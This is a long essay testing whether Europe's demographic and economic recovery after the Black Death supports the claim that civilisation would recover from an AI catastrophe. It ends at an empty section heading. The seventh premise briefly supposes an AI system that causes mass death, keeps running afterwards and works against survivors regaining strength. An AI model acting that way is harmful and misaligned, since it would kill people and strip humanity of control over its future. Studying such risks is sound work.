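# Does Europe's Recovery from the Black Death Show That Civilisation Would Recover from an AI Catastrophe?

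## The argument and the assumptions it rests on

The Black Death was an epidemic of plague that spread across Europe and the Middle East between 1347 and 1352. It entered Europe in October 1347, when ships from Kaffa, in the Crimea, brought Genoese merchants and the disease to the Sicilian port of Messina. The economists Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama estimate that it killed between 30 and 50 per cent of the population, in a review excerpted by the blog Conversable Economist in *Some Economics of the Black Death* (2022).

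*Disasters and History* (Van Bavel, Curtis and colleagues, 2020) classes the Black Death among the shocks that kill people but leave capital untouched. Such an event is a pure population shock. Most floods destroy capital but spare people, and the worst earthquakes kill people and destroy capital. Europeans who survived the plague had the same fields, houses, mills, ploughs and animals as before, shared among fewer people.

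In the centuries after the Black Death, Europe's population returned to its old size, survivors in several regions earned more than their parents had, and the continent eventually industrialised. Some writers on catastrophic risk take this as evidence that a civilisation can lose a very large share of its population and recover. By the same reasoning, if an AI system, or people using one, killed a large share of humanity, the event would be terrible but not final, provided the survivors could rebuild their population, economy and technology.

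### What would have to recover

The usual explanation of Europe's recovery goes back to Thomas Malthus, who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. In a Malthusian economy, a fixed resource such as land limits output, and population grows when income per person is high and shrinks when it is low.

If forty people die in a village of a hundred that farms all the land within reach, the sixty survivors give up the stony hillside and keep the good valley fields, with all the village's oxen and ploughs to work them. The harvest falls by less than forty per cent, so each survivor eats better. Better-fed people marry younger and have more children, and fewer of those children die. As the village grows, families return to the hillside and the harvest per person drops, until births again equal deaths and growth stops. Economists call that resting point the steady state, and the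 response of births and deaths to income the population feedback.

In this model the survivors' prosperity is temporary, because the gain shrinks as the population grows back. The gain also depends on what the disaster left behind. If a fire had destroyed forty per cent of the fields, oxen and ploughs as well as killing the forty people, each survivor would have had as much to work with as before, and nothing would have pushed the population back up. This is an all-factor shock, which destroys people and the other means of production in the same proportion. On a rival account, the Smithian view (after Adam Smith), larger populations make people richer by widening markets and the division of labour, so mass death makes the survivors poorer even if all the fields, oxen and ploughs remain.

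"Recovery" can therefore mean three different things, and they need not come together:

- Population recovers when there are as many people as before the shock.
- Income per person recovers when the average person is as well off as before. In a Malthusian economy after a pure population shock it never drops in the first place, and the later change is a decline from a temporary high.
- Technological capacity recovers when a society can again make what it could make before. This is the sense that matters most for an industrial civilisation. A Happier World, a video series that summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's work on the subject, defines civilisational collapse as the loss of the ability to create most industrial and postindustrial technology.

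A society that takes a thousand years to return to its old level has still recovered. Most discussions of existential risk depend on the weaker property of recoverability, which means keeping a realistic chance of recovery, however long it takes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three existential outcomes. Extinction means that no humans remain. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over its long-term future and any realistic way of regaining it, even if people live in material comfort. A catastrophe of any size falls outside all three if people survive, can restore enough of their civilisation and can still govern themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki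 add that a restored civilisation need not have today's institutions or technologies.

Some estimates of risk seem to disagree widely because only some of them include collapses that people can recover from. The astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of a civilisational collapse at one in two, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord later put the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six. Ord explained in Oxford Alumni's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* that Rees had counted collapses after which "things might pick up", while he counted only those from which humanity never recovers. Anyone who thinks that recovery is nearly certain can accept an estimate like Rees's and still regard existential risk as small.

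### Where the argument comes from

The comparison between the plague and modern catastrophe is older than worries about AI. In the early 1960s, the US Air Force wanted to know what would follow a nuclear war. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, published a survey of historical disasters by the economist Jack Hirshleifer in April 1963. According to *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (2023), a chapter from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, Hirshleifer found that societies stayed relatively peaceful and economies recovered quickly where property rights were fairly secure and governments avoided economy-wide price controls.

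The cases behind that finding differed widely. In the Allied fire-bombing of Hamburg in 1943, about half of the buildings burned but fewer than 3 per cent of the people at risk died, and within a few months the city had regained 80 per cent of its productivity. In Russia the worst damage came from policy. The Bolsheviks requisitioned harvests and conscripted labour, and by 1920 industrial output had fallen to about a fifth of its 1913 level. After the government legalised private trade in 1921, output rose within two years to 75 per cent above its 1920 level. Together, the cases show that people can replace buildings fairly quickly if country and town keep exchanging food for manufactured goods, and that without this exchange an economy can collapse even when its buildings are intact.

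Hirshleifer examined the plague in a separate memorandum, *Disaster and Recovery* (1966). It described a first decade of disorganisation, with people fleeing the cities and labour suddenly scarce, but also of rapid recovery, with no fundamental break in the economic or political system. Europe cannot have replaced its dead in ten years, so this was a recovery of economic and political order rather than population. Over the following century, Western Europe's economic advance slowed or reversed, and Hirshleifer left open how much of that to blame on the first epidemic and how much on wars, a possibly changing climate and the plague's repeated returns. In the summary, Hirshleifer warned that direct inferences about nuclear war "can hardly be drawn" from the fourteenth century, and drew the narrower conclusion that history does not support the claim that massive disaster *necessarily* brings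 social collapse or an economic downward spiral.

That is a modest claim, and it is much easier to defend than the one people now tend to draw from the plague. A single case of recovery shows that collapse is not inevitable, but not that recovery is likely. Hirshleifer went a little further in *Economic Recovery* (1965), where he expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but held that the historical record gave no grounds for pessimism about ultimate recovery. He wrote it as a chapter for a book the physicist Eugene Wigner was editing on civil defence, which only makes sense if survivors have something to live for.

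Not everyone who compared the Black Death with nuclear war at the time found the comparison reassuring. *Langer Says Black Death Provides Comparisons*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports that the Harvard historian William Langer told a meeting of physicians in Boston in 1963 that the plague held valuable lessons about how people behave in a disaster. But he thought that a nuclear attack would far exceed any epidemic in deaths, suddenness and destruction, and that survivors would see it as something people had chosen to do. He also listed the plague among the causes of an economic stagnation that lasted until 1500.

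Hirshleifer's later views were more guarded as well. In an encyclopedia article also called *Disaster and Recovery*, Hirshleifer wrote that successful recovery is "by no means universal", citing the ancient Cretans, the Maya and the centuries after the fall of Rome as counterexamples. The article distinguishes disasters that strike a community from those that strike a whole society. A bombed or flooded town can draw on the country around it. When famine, pandemic or total war hits everyone, there is no such outside help, and the division of labour on which a modern economy depends is at risk.

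The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why recovery matters so much. The EA Forum's *Derek Parfit* describes three outcomes that he asked readers to compare in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much larger than the difference between the first and second, though most people think the first difference is larger. He reasoned that extinction would also cut off everything that later generations might have done, over a future far longer than the few thousand years of civilisation so far.

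Parfit's reasoning assumes that the remaining 1 per cent would rebuild. If their descendants stayed few and poor for as long as the species survived, much of the value that Parfit had in mind would still be lost. The forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* describes this case, in which population, science, technology and industry never return to their earlier levels. The plague entered the philosophical discussion as evidence against such a collapse. In a 2020 essay, which the news site CuencaHighLife reprinted as *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history's worst-case scenarios*, Ord wrote that civilisation in the areas affected by the great plagues had been seen to "falter, but recover".

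MacAskill made the fullest use of the Black Death example in *What We Owe The Future* (2022). The book's chapter on collapse compares the plague with the bombing of Hiroshima, which regained its population in about a decade. According to a summary by A Happier World, the plague did little to hold back Europe's technological and economic development, and the population was back at its old level two centuries later. If 99 per cent of people died today, the argument continues, about 80 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have machines, buildings, libraries and some surviving engineers and farmers. Humanity would therefore probably recover, according to the summary, though it might take centuries. The animation studio Kurzgesagt, which had MacAskill among its advisers, brought the plague example to a much wider audience and added that the Industrial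 Revolution began only two centuries after the population had recovered.

MacAskill is more careful in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*. In the note on Hiroshima, he describes the book's examples as ones of "strikingly speedy recovery", chosen to show how resilient people can be. Examples chosen for their speed cannot show how often recovery is speedy. In another note, he credits the researcher Matthew van der Merwe with an objection to the comparison with 2500 BC. A six-year-old who weighs twenty kilograms is healthy, but an adult who shrinks to that weight dies. Similarly, a world that has fallen to 80 million people may be in a very different condition from one that has grown to that number.

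### The seven premises

MacAskill's chapter on collapse is about disasters such as nuclear war and climate change. He discusses AI in a separate chapter, mainly as a way one set of values could become permanent. So the claim that survivors of an AI catastrophe would recover as Europe did goes further than the best-known users of this evidence have gone. Hirshleifer's narrow conclusion needs little more than the fact that Europe did not collapse, but a prediction about survivors of an AI catastrophe needs something close to all of the following assumptions.

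1. Europe's population recovered, and did so quickly. How quick two centuries is depends on the purpose. Next to the future that Parfit had in mind it is a short delay, but it is also about eight generations, and any further disaster in that time would strike a society still below its old strength.

2. The survivors were better off. This is the evidence against a downward spiral, in which each loss of people makes the rest poorer and less able to replace them. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) report that wages and income per person rose after a highly disruptive start, but that the rise lasted only in some parts of Europe.

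3. Malthusian feedback caused the recovery. Population might also have grown back because the plague eventually stopped returning, or because people moved into emptied places from elsewhere. If so, the history contains no self-correcting mechanism that one could expect to operate again.

4. The same pattern holds for mass deaths in general. Even for the Black Death it was uneven: van Bavel and colleagues note that population developed differently afterwards in the Low Countries, England, Spain and Egypt. There is a question of scale as well, since a society that keeps more than half of its people is poor evidence about one that keeps a hundredth.

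5. The feedback would work in a modern population. It requires that people who become richer have more surviving children, and that the death of many people makes the rest richer. Medieval peasants lived off land. Most people today do not, and the richest countries have some of the lowest birth rates.

6. Survivors could rebuild industry and knowledge. Fourteenth-century Europe never had to do this, since its tools were ones that a village smith or carpenter could make and many such craftsmen lived. An industrial society depends on long chains of specialists, and a much smaller population might be unable to fill them.

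7. An AI catastrophe would resemble the plague, both in what it destroyed and in coming to an end. A disaster that wrecked power stations, farmland or governments along with people would be closer to an all-factor shock. The plague also had no aims. It came back many times, but it did not take over the land or work to stop the survivors from regaining their strength, and an AI system that had caused a catastrophe might still be running afterwards.

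## How long Europe's population took to recover

Whether Europe recovered quickly depends on how many people the plague killed and when the population returned to its earlier size, and nobody recorded either figure at the time. Published estimates of the death toll range from about 30 to about 60 per cent of the population. The evidence on timing is better, and most of it points to a slower recovery than popular accounts describe.

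### Counting the dead

No fourteenth-century government took a census, so historians estimate plague deaths from records kept for other purposes. Manor courts, which ran the business of a lord's estate, recorded the tenants who died and the heirs who took over their land. Tax lists from before and after the plague show how many taxpayers had gone. Historians also use testaments, guild records and tombstones. Chroniclers gave totals too, but some were impossible. *Pandemics, places, and populations* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) gives the example of the German port of Lübeck, where some chroniclers reported about 90,000 dead in a town of roughly 25,000. The deaths of 11 of the 30 city councillors, two of the five town clerks and 27 per cent of the property owners suggest that the plague killed about a third of the town, or 9,000 people.

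For other places they relied on a compilation by George Christakos and colleagues that covers 274 localities. Percentage estimates exist for 177 of these, and the other 97 took some guesswork. Where only a description survives, the economists counted a town that "escaped" as losing 5 per cent of its people and a "decimated" one as losing 80 per cent. Where the records cover only priests, they lowered the figure a little, because priests seem to have died at a slightly higher rate than everyone else. The average loss across all 274 localities, weighted by population, is 38.9 per cent, which is the main support for the usual figure of 40 per cent.

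Death rates varied widely around that average. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) gives provisional rates of 55 per cent for England and Scotland, 50 per cent for Italy, France and Spain, 32.5 per cent for the Netherlands, 25 per cent for Poland and 22.5 per cent for Germany and Belgium. Some of these rates summarise widely differing estimates. Those for Spain run from 30 to 62.5 per cent, so the plague may have killed between 1.7 million and 3.4 million of its roughly 5.5 million people.

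The best-documented places are also often towns in a handful of regions, while at least three quarters of the people in every part of Europe lived in the countryside. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, tried to get round this by using pollen. Mud at the bottom of lakes and bogs traps pollen as it builds up, so a core drilled from it preserves a rough history of what grew nearby. If half the farmers in a district die, the survivors plough less land, cereal pollen declines, and pollen from shrubs and then trees increases as fields go wild.

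Researchers compared pollen samples from the century before the plague with samples from the century after, using 1,634 samples from 261 sites in 19 present-day countries, grouped into 21 regions. Cereal farming shrank sharply in some regions and held steady or grew in others. In central Italy, woodland spread over abandoned fields. In Poland, farming expanded, which fits what historians already knew about Polish growth in that century and the record of a tax that Poles paid to the pope. The researchers concluded that the Black Death devastated parts of Europe and had little or no effect on others.

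Pollen is direct evidence of farming but only indirect evidence of deaths, so a region that lost many people but soon drew in settlers might look untouched. But the settlers would have had to arrive quickly, because in 16 of the 19 regions where the 25 years before and after the plague could be compared, cereals changed in the same direction as over the longer period. A death rate near 50 per cent across the whole continent therefore looks doubtful.

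The estimate that the plague killed 40 per cent of Europe's population depends partly on whether the countryside suffered as badly as the towns. Jedwab and colleagues think it did, because the disease spread mainly through the fleas of black rats, and a rat colony might live with one household in the countryside but be shared among several in a crowded town. Izdebski and colleagues suspect that crowding and poor sanitation made the plague worse in towns. If they are right, 40 per cent is too high, and Europe's eventual recovery is less impressive because there were fewer deaths to make up for.

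### A century of further decline

England has the best long series of population estimates. Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011), in *English Medieval Population*, tracked the number of tenants on individual manors over time, weighted the manors so that no region dominated, and set the overall level using the poll tax of 1377, a tax on adults. To estimate the total population from the number of taxpayers, they had to assume how many children there were and how many adults escaped the collectors. Earlier historians' assumptions differed widely and led to totals from 2.2 million to 3.2 million. Broadberry and colleagues assumed that 37.5 per cent of the population were children and that the collectors missed about 10 per cent, which gives 2.5 million.

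| Year | Population of England (millions) | Share of 1348 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1315 | 4.69 | 98% |
| 1325 | 4.12 | 86% |
| 1348 | 4.81 | 100% |
| 1351 | 2.60 | 54% |
| 1377 | 2.50 | 52% |
| 1450 | 1.90 | 40% |
| 1522 | 2.35 | 49% |
| 1541 | 2.83 | 59% |

The plague killed nearly half of England's population in three years, and numbers kept falling for a century. In 1450 England had only 11 per cent more people than in 1086, the year of Domesday Book. By 1541 it had recovered about a third of its losses since 1348. It returned to its 1348 level of 4.8 million in the seventeenth century. To do so by 1600, it would have had to grow about twice as fast after 1541 as it did between 1450 and 1541.

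The first rows of the table show that medieval England's population could recover quickly. The Great Famine that began in 1315 cut it by 12 per cent, but it then grew by roughly 0.7 per cent a year and by 1348 was larger than before the famine. At that rate, the population would have grown from 2.6 million in 1351 back to 4.8 million by about 1440.

England's population stayed low partly because the plague came back. Broadberry and colleagues think that numbers almost certainly recovered a little after 1351, but that national outbreaks in 1361–62, 1369 and 1375 then reversed the gain. They add that the damage may have lasted so long because the later outbreaks killed mainly the young, who would have had the next generation of children. Jedwab and colleagues note that population kept falling until about 1450 in many parts of Europe, partly because of repeated plague.

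Outbreaks recurred for about two and a half centuries, either because the bacterium survived among rodents in Europe or because trade kept bringing it back from Asia. Most were more local and less deadly than the first, and after 1400 they tended to strike towns. In 1348 neither doctors nor governments had any effective response. In 1377 the Adriatic port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, introduced quarantine, keeping travellers from infected places apart for a month before letting them in. Quarantine could help the population recover by protecting children from later outbreaks. But it was far from a complete defence, and an outbreak in Italy in the 1630s was unusually destructive.

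It remains in dispute when England's population stopped falling. The manor records become too thin to use after 1450, and at least one historian, Richard Smith, has argued that the decline continued for another half century. Broadberry and colleagues reply that the population would then have had to grow implausibly fast to reach its 1541 level. They also point out that wages began to fall around 1450, as one would expect if workers were becoming less scarce, and that the Crown's leading landholders, whose families the records cover best, were consistently replacing themselves by the 1460s.

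The other dispute is about the size of England's population before the plague. Gregory Clark's *The long march of history* reconstructs farm wages from 1209 to 1869, and its results fit best with a peak of nearly 6 million people around 1300. On that figure, England's population in 1541 was still less than half its medieval peak, and full recovery came later still. Broadberry and colleagues object that Clark's method relies too heavily on records from Essex, where population trends were unusual because London was close, and that English farms could not have fed so many people. Their case seems stronger, but none of the figures in this dispute implies a faster recovery.

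Northern Italy followed a similar path. Its population began to recover only in the sixteenth century, according to Jedwab and colleagues, which left it little time before the plague of the 1630s. Spain's recovery is harder to date because estimates of deaths in the first wave vary so widely that nobody can be sure how many people Spain had to replace. Jedwab and colleagues estimate that Europe as a whole returned to its earlier population around 1600, about 250 years after the Black Death.

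Governments may have influenced how soon populations recovered. *Debasement and demography in England and France in the Later Middle Ages* (Mayhew and Ball, 2022) compares England with countries that debased their coinage more heavily, putting less silver in each coin. Prices rose in those countries, and their populations and economies recovered earlier than England's. If that link is causal, policy partly caused England's slow recovery, and how well survivors of another catastrophe recovered might also depend on what their rulers did.

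### What happened in 165 cities

Much of the optimism about the speed of recovery comes from evidence about towns. Jedwab and colleagues matched their data on death rates with estimates of city populations at intervals from 1100 to 1750. This gave them 165 cities that already existed in 1300 and held about 60 per cent of western Europe's urban population. They compared the later growth of cities that lost a larger share of their people with that of cities that lost a smaller share.

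The comparison is only fair if the plague did not single out cities that were already heading for decline or growth. There is good evidence that it did not. Death rates were unrelated to a city's size in 1300 or to how well trade routes connected it to other cities. Before 1300, the cities that would later suffer most had grown no faster or slower than the rest. Death rates also differed widely between neighbouring cities. The plague killed about 80 per cent of people in Trento but 45 per cent in nearby Verona, and 60 per cent in Venice but only 15 per cent in Milan. Chance played a large part. For example, the ships that brought the plague to Messina were bound for Genoa and could have stopped elsewhere.

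Jedwab and colleagues also ran a stricter test that used only the differences in deaths caused by three accidents of timing and place. Cities suffered more if they were infected early in the epidemic, or if their outbreak peaked in summer, when fleas are most active, rather than in winter. Cities with easy access to Messina also suffered more, even after allowing for how well connected they were in general. In all three cases, the results for 1400 were close to those of the simple comparison once the researchers allowed for other differences between cities, although the test based on season is statistically weak.

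The main result is that every ten-percentage-point increase in a city's death rate left it 8.7 per cent smaller in 1400, relative to its size in 1300. Half a century after the plague, cities had recovered hardly any of the loss. The effect was much smaller by 1500 and indistinguishable from zero by 1600.

The estimated effect for 1600 is indistinguishable from zero, but it is also very imprecise. The data are consistent with the loss of an extra ten percentage points of its population leaving a city anywhere from 12 per cent smaller to 19 per cent larger. The method also compares cities only with each other, so it can show that the harder-hit cities caught up with the rest, but it would give the same result if all of them had stayed small. Separate totals show that the cities of 1300, taken together, had regained their old population by 1500. New towns had appeared as well, and the share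 of Europeans living in towns rose from about 8 per cent before the plague to 13 per cent in 1600.

Whole regions seem to have done worse than single cities at first, though the regional figures are too imprecise to be confident of the difference. Across 68 states, a death rate of 10 per cent was associated with an urban population 13 to 15 per cent lower in 1400, so the eventual loss was larger than the number of dead. Cities also suffered when their neighbours did, and people founded fewer new towns in badly hit areas. Jedwab and colleagues suggest that this supports the Smithian view.

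### Refilling a city is different from regrowing a population

The cities recovered mainly because people moved into them. Barcelona regained its old size within five years and Lübeck within ten, according to the figures Jedwab and colleagues use, and Venice took 25 years after losing 60 per cent of its people. To do that through births alone, births would have had to exceed deaths by more than 30 per thousand people every year. No population managed that before the twentieth century, and in most pre-industrial cities more people died than were born.

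There is also direct evidence of this movement. York admitted 365 per cent more freemen, people with the right to trade in the city, in the year of the plague. Orvieto, in Italy, offered newcomers immediate citizenship and ten years without taxes or military service. In England, villages disappeared more often in counties where fewer people had died, and mostly in places far from any town. The most likely explanation is that their inhabitants left for the better land and higher wages of the emptier counties. Newcomers preferred places with lasting advantages, so ports and members of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading towns, regained their populations fastest.

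Suppose a city of 10,000 loses half its people and 5,000 villagers move in. The city has recovered completely, but the region has no more people than it had just after the epidemic. The region may even grow more slowly from then on, because the villagers have moved from a healthier place to one where deaths outnumber births. Jedwab and colleagues accept that only births could restore Europe's total population. Their summary for the economics site VoxEU attributes the quick recovery of hard-hit areas to migration, not to higher fertility or lower mortality. The recovery of those areas is therefore very little evidence of how fast Europe's population grew.

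A single city can give a misleading picture of a country's recovery. London may have made up most of its first losses during the 1350s as migrants arrived, though some historians describe it as depopulated for many years. It held its position by taking trade from regional capitals such as York. Winchester had between 5,000 and 8,000 people before the plague but only 3,000 in 1377, and it never regained its old importance. Because London recovered partly through the decline of Winchester and York, its population alone would make England appear to have recovered within a decade.

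The 2020 survey by Jedwab and colleagues gives two conflicting times for Florence to regain its population, "many centuries" in one place and 30 years in another. The longer period is easier to believe. Woodland was spreading over the fields of central Italy at the time, so it seems unlikely that the countryside could have supplied enough migrants to more than double a large city's population in a generation. The 30-year figure is also a reason for caution about the other very fast recoveries listed with it.

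The first premise holds only in part. Europe's population did recover, and the plague is good evidence that a society can lose 40 per cent of its people and eventually recover. Some well-placed towns recovered rapidly, but Europe as a whole needed about 250 years, and England nearly 300. The figure of two centuries in popular accounts matches the average for cities in *Pandemics and cities*, the published version of the city study, but cities could draw people from the countryside. Survivors of a worldwide catastrophe would have no such reserve and would have to rely on births from the beginning.

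## What happened to wages and income per person

The argument's second premise is that the plague's survivors were better off, which would mean that Europe avoided a downward spiral. Economic historians test this premise with two measures. A real wage is the amount of goods a worker's pay will buy, so it falls when prices rise faster than pay. GDP per head is the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population, and it includes rents and profits as well as wages. After the Black Death, the two often changed by very different amounts, and in Florence they at first moved in opposite directions.

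### The first years

At first most survivors were probably poorer. Jedwab and colleagues report that in England real wages fell by about 20 per cent in two years, and GDP per head fell by 6 per cent between 1348 and 1349. In Spain real wages were 9 per cent lower by 1350 and GDP per head 3.3 per cent lower. Crops went unharvested and building projects stopped.

Much of the fall in real wages came from rising prices. Between 1348 and 1350, prices rose by 27 per cent in England and 19 per cent in northern Italy, because the survivors had inherited the coins of the dead and each had more money to spend on a smaller supply of goods. A labourer whose pay rose by 10 per cent while prices rose by 27 per cent could buy about 13 per cent less than before.

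Governments also tried to stop pay from rising. England's rulers issued an emergency ordinance in 1349 and then the Statute of Labourers in 1351, which limited money wages. France and Castile introduced similar laws in 1351. Jedwab and colleagues think the English limits worked well during the 1350s and less well afterwards, but the limits clearly held back some workers more than others. *Unreal Wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2016) puts a farm labourer's daily pay at about 1.5 pence in the 1330s and 2.8 pence in the 1350s, a rise of more than 80 per cent. Men hired by the year did much worse. On the Berkeley estate in the west of England, managers raised the cash pay of their permanent farm workers after the plague, but the estate's auditors refused to allow it until the 1360s.

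Florence was an exception. The real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87 per cent between 1348 and 1350, and those of skilled workers by 27 per cent, while GDP per head fell by about 1.5 per cent. The city let wages rise for urban workers but not for rural labourers, who had to buy food at inflated prices and faced fines if they left their farms to look for better work. The wage figures cover the urban workers, who fared better than the rural labourers.

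The disruption was brief, at least in England. GDP per head in the 1350s was about a quarter higher than in the 1340s.

### Why mass death can make people richer or poorer

When many people die, survivors' incomes change in two opposite ways. The Malthusian effect raises them, because each survivor has more good land and tools to work with.

The Smithian effect comes from trade. Suppose a smith makes a living by selling nails and ploughshares to ten villages. If half the villagers die, he has too few customers, so he takes up farming and makes tools only in winter. The villagers then have to mend their own ploughs, slowly and badly. Merchants have a similar problem, because a half-empty ship costs nearly as much to run as a full one. Everyone does more kinds of work and is less good at each, so each person produces less.

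Whether survivors ended up better off depended on how scarce land had been and how much people relied on trade. Survivors got much better farms in places where families had been crowded onto poor soil. If good land was already plentiful, they gained little from having more of it and still lost customers.

### England and northern Italy

Over the following century, English workers gained a great deal by some measures. The table shows how many "baskets" a year's pay would buy, using decade averages from Humphries and Weisdorf. One basket keeps one adult for a year and includes 234 kilograms of bread, 26 kilograms of meat, 182 litres of beer and some fuel. The figures for day labourers are based on 250 days of work a year, which is the usual assumption but a doubtful one.

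| Decade | Day labourer (baskets) | Labourer on a yearly contract (baskets) | GDP per head (1700 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1330s | 1.89 | 1.24 | 48 |
| 1350s | 2.86 | 1.25 | 63 |
| 1370s | 3.50 | 1.37 | 59 |
| 1400s | 3.93 | 1.77 | 71 |
| 1460s | 3.71 | 2.15 | 67 |
| 1500s | 3.38 | 2.11 | 69 |
| 1550s | 2.34 | 1.84 | 70 |
| 1640s | 1.86 | 1.65 | 62 |

A day's pay bought twice as much in the 1400s as in the 1330s, while GDP per head rose by about half. Jedwab and colleagues, who use the wages of London building labourers, date the peak in wages to the mid-fifteenth century. The farm wages in the table peaked earlier but stayed close to that level until about 1500. They then fell as the population grew, and by the 1640s a day's pay bought no more than it had before the plague, though GDP per head was still nearly 30 per cent higher.

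One explanation for the gap between wages and GDP per head is that the Smithian effect cancelled part of the Malthusian one. Trade became more expensive after the plague, and England's wool exports declined. But wages could have risen faster than GDP per head even if trade had not suffered. GDP includes landlords' rents, which fell when tenants became scarce, so part of the workers' gain was income that landlords lost. If labourers also worked fewer days, yearly output would rise much less than the daily wage.

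In northern Italy real wages and GDP per head rose by similar amounts in the fifty years after the plague. This is weaker evidence of a simple Malthusian response than it seems, because historians estimated Italian GDP largely from incomes and from assumptions about how spending changes with income, and such estimates tend to follow wages. English GDP, by contrast, was estimated from records of output. Wages and GDP per head in northern Italy both started to fall when the population began to recover in the sixteenth century, and kept falling until the nineteenth.

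### Spain, where income fell

Spain's survivors did worse, although Spain may have lost fewer people than its neighbours. Álvarez-Nogal, Prados de la Escosura and Santiago-Caballero (2020), in *Economic effects of the Black Death*, assume that the population shrank by a quarter between 1347 and 1351, well below the 40 per cent that Jedwab and colleagues estimate for Europe as a whole. Income per head fell sharply until the 1370s and reached its lowest point early in the fifteenth century. It did not exceed its 1340s level until the early nineteenth century, except perhaps for a time in the sixteenth.

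The likely reason is that land in Spain was not scarce. Christian kingdoms had taken large territories from Muslim rulers in the preceding centuries and had few people to settle them. In 1300 Spain had about 9 people per square kilometre, compared with 30 in England and Wales and 42 in Italy. Yet 8 per cent of Spaniards lived in towns, twice the English share. Álvarez-Nogal and colleagues describe a frontier economy in which a small rural population raised sheep and sold wool and food to the towns. When the plague killed many of these people, farmers abandoned large areas, trade routes failed, and peasants who had produced for urban markets went back to feeding themselves.

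The evidence on Spanish wages is less clear. Jedwab and colleagues write in one place that real wages fell steeply until the end of the fourteenth century, and in another that they rose after the Black Death while income per head declined. Álvarez-Nogal and colleagues support the first account for the early decades. Money wages rose, but prices rose faster, and in Castile prices were four or five times higher in 1390 than in 1345. The second account may describe a later period, since wages rose relative to income per head between the late 1370s and the 1420s. But that could happen even if wages were falling, as long as income per head fell faster. Income per head fell in both accounts.

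The size of that fall is uncertain too. Prados de la Escosura, Álvarez-Nogal and Santiago-Caballero (2020) describe the method behind the Spanish figures in *Growth Recurring in Preindustrial Spain*. They had no direct records of harvests before 1402, so they inferred farm output from wages and land rents. They estimated the rest of the economy from the share of people living in towns, drawing a straight line between figures for 1340 and 1420 that they call "highly conjectural". A straight line cannot capture a sudden collapse of urban trade in 1348, so the sharp drop in the series must come mostly from wages and rents. The drop is therefore not independent evidence that income fell along with wages.

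War would probably have caused some of Spain's losses after 1348 even without the plague. When a Castilian army camped in Murcia in 1364 and 1365, it took grain and rice off the market, and prices doubled or trebled. Spain is still a serious counterexample to the idea that survivors of mass death are bound to be richer, because the frontier explanation fits its low population density and large towns and doesn't depend on the exact size of the fall.

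Spain did not collapse either. *The Rise and Fall of Spain* dates the return of growth to the 1390s, while newer estimates put it a few decades later. By the 1470s the wool trade had revived, and Spain was catching up with the richer parts of Europe.

### The dispute over the "golden age"

The nineteenth-century historian Thorold Rogers called the fifteenth century and the first quarter of the sixteenth "the Golden Age of the English labourer". *Wage Stickiness and Monetary Changes* notes that the phrase is still in use, but places labourers' affluence long after the first epidemics.

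Hatcher (2018), in *Seven Centuries of Unreal Wages*, objects to the wage evidence. The long wage series come from men on large building projects and from farm labourers who mostly worked part-time. To estimate yearly income, historians multiply their daily pay by a guess at the number of days they worked. Many people in medieval England farmed their own land, and those who sold grain may have earned less when grain became cheap. Hatcher also doubts that an ordinary labourer could find 250 days of well-paid work a year, because that would have made him richer than many people who held land.

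Humphries and Weisdorf tried to avoid guessing how many days men worked by collecting 5,519 payments to unskilled men hired by the year between 1260 and 1850, who received cash along with food and usually lodging. Comparing these payments with day wages also gives an estimate of the working year. In the 1370s a yearly contract was worth about 320 pence and a day's work paid 3.27 pence, so a day labourer needed about 98 days to earn as much. If men could move freely between the two kinds of work, both should have paid about the same over a year, which implies that day labourers worked only about 100 days.

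That figure is probably too low. The labour laws pushed some people into yearly service at fixed rates, and men with a choice seem to have preferred day work, so yearly service and day work may not have paid the same. Jedwab and colleagues cite the historian Ian Blanchard's estimate that peasants worked about 264 days a year when population was high and 200 to 210 after the plague. Part of the drop came from holidays. Not counting those that fell on Sundays, there were between 20 and 27 a year before 1348 and about 40 by the mid-fifteenth century.

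Another weakness is how Humphries and Weisdorf value food and lodging. They count it as exactly one basket in every decade, so their series would miss any improvement in what servants ate. The series might also exaggerate some of the later gains. Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs (2024), in *(In-kind) Wages and labour relations in the Middle Ages*, found that English farm workers received most of their pay in kind until the late fourteenth century, and that employers shifted towards cash from the 1370s. Cash payments in the yearly series begin to climb at the same time. Where an employer had only replaced grain with coins of the same value, the series would record a rise even though the worker's total pay had not changed.

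These corrections bring the estimates closer together. If a day's pay doubled and the working year shrank as much as Blanchard thinks, yearly earnings rose by about 60 per cent between the 1330s and the 1400s. Pay under yearly contracts rose by 43 per cent and GDP per head by 48 per cent. A gain of roughly half is still large, but it is much more believable than a doubling.

Historians still dispute why people worked less. Dyer, who replied to Hatcher in *A Golden Age Rediscovered* (2015), had argued in earlier work that labourers set themselves a target in cash or goods and stopped when they reached it. On that view they took some of their gains as free time, and their incomes understate how much better off they were. If they could not find work, their incomes are a roughly accurate measure. The court records support Dyer for the first decades, since they are full of employers who paid illegal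 wages or hired runaway workers, which they would have had little reason to do if labour was easy to get. The records are weaker evidence for the fifteenth century.

Evidence from diet does not depend on estimates of the length of the working year. Pamuk (2007), in *The Black Death and the origins of the 'Great Divergence' across Europe*, notes that wheat became cheaper after the plague while the prices of meat, cheese and barley held up, because people were eating better and drinking more beer. This suggests that living standards rose, since poor people do not usually switch from bread to meat when they become poorer.

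### Who gained, and for how long

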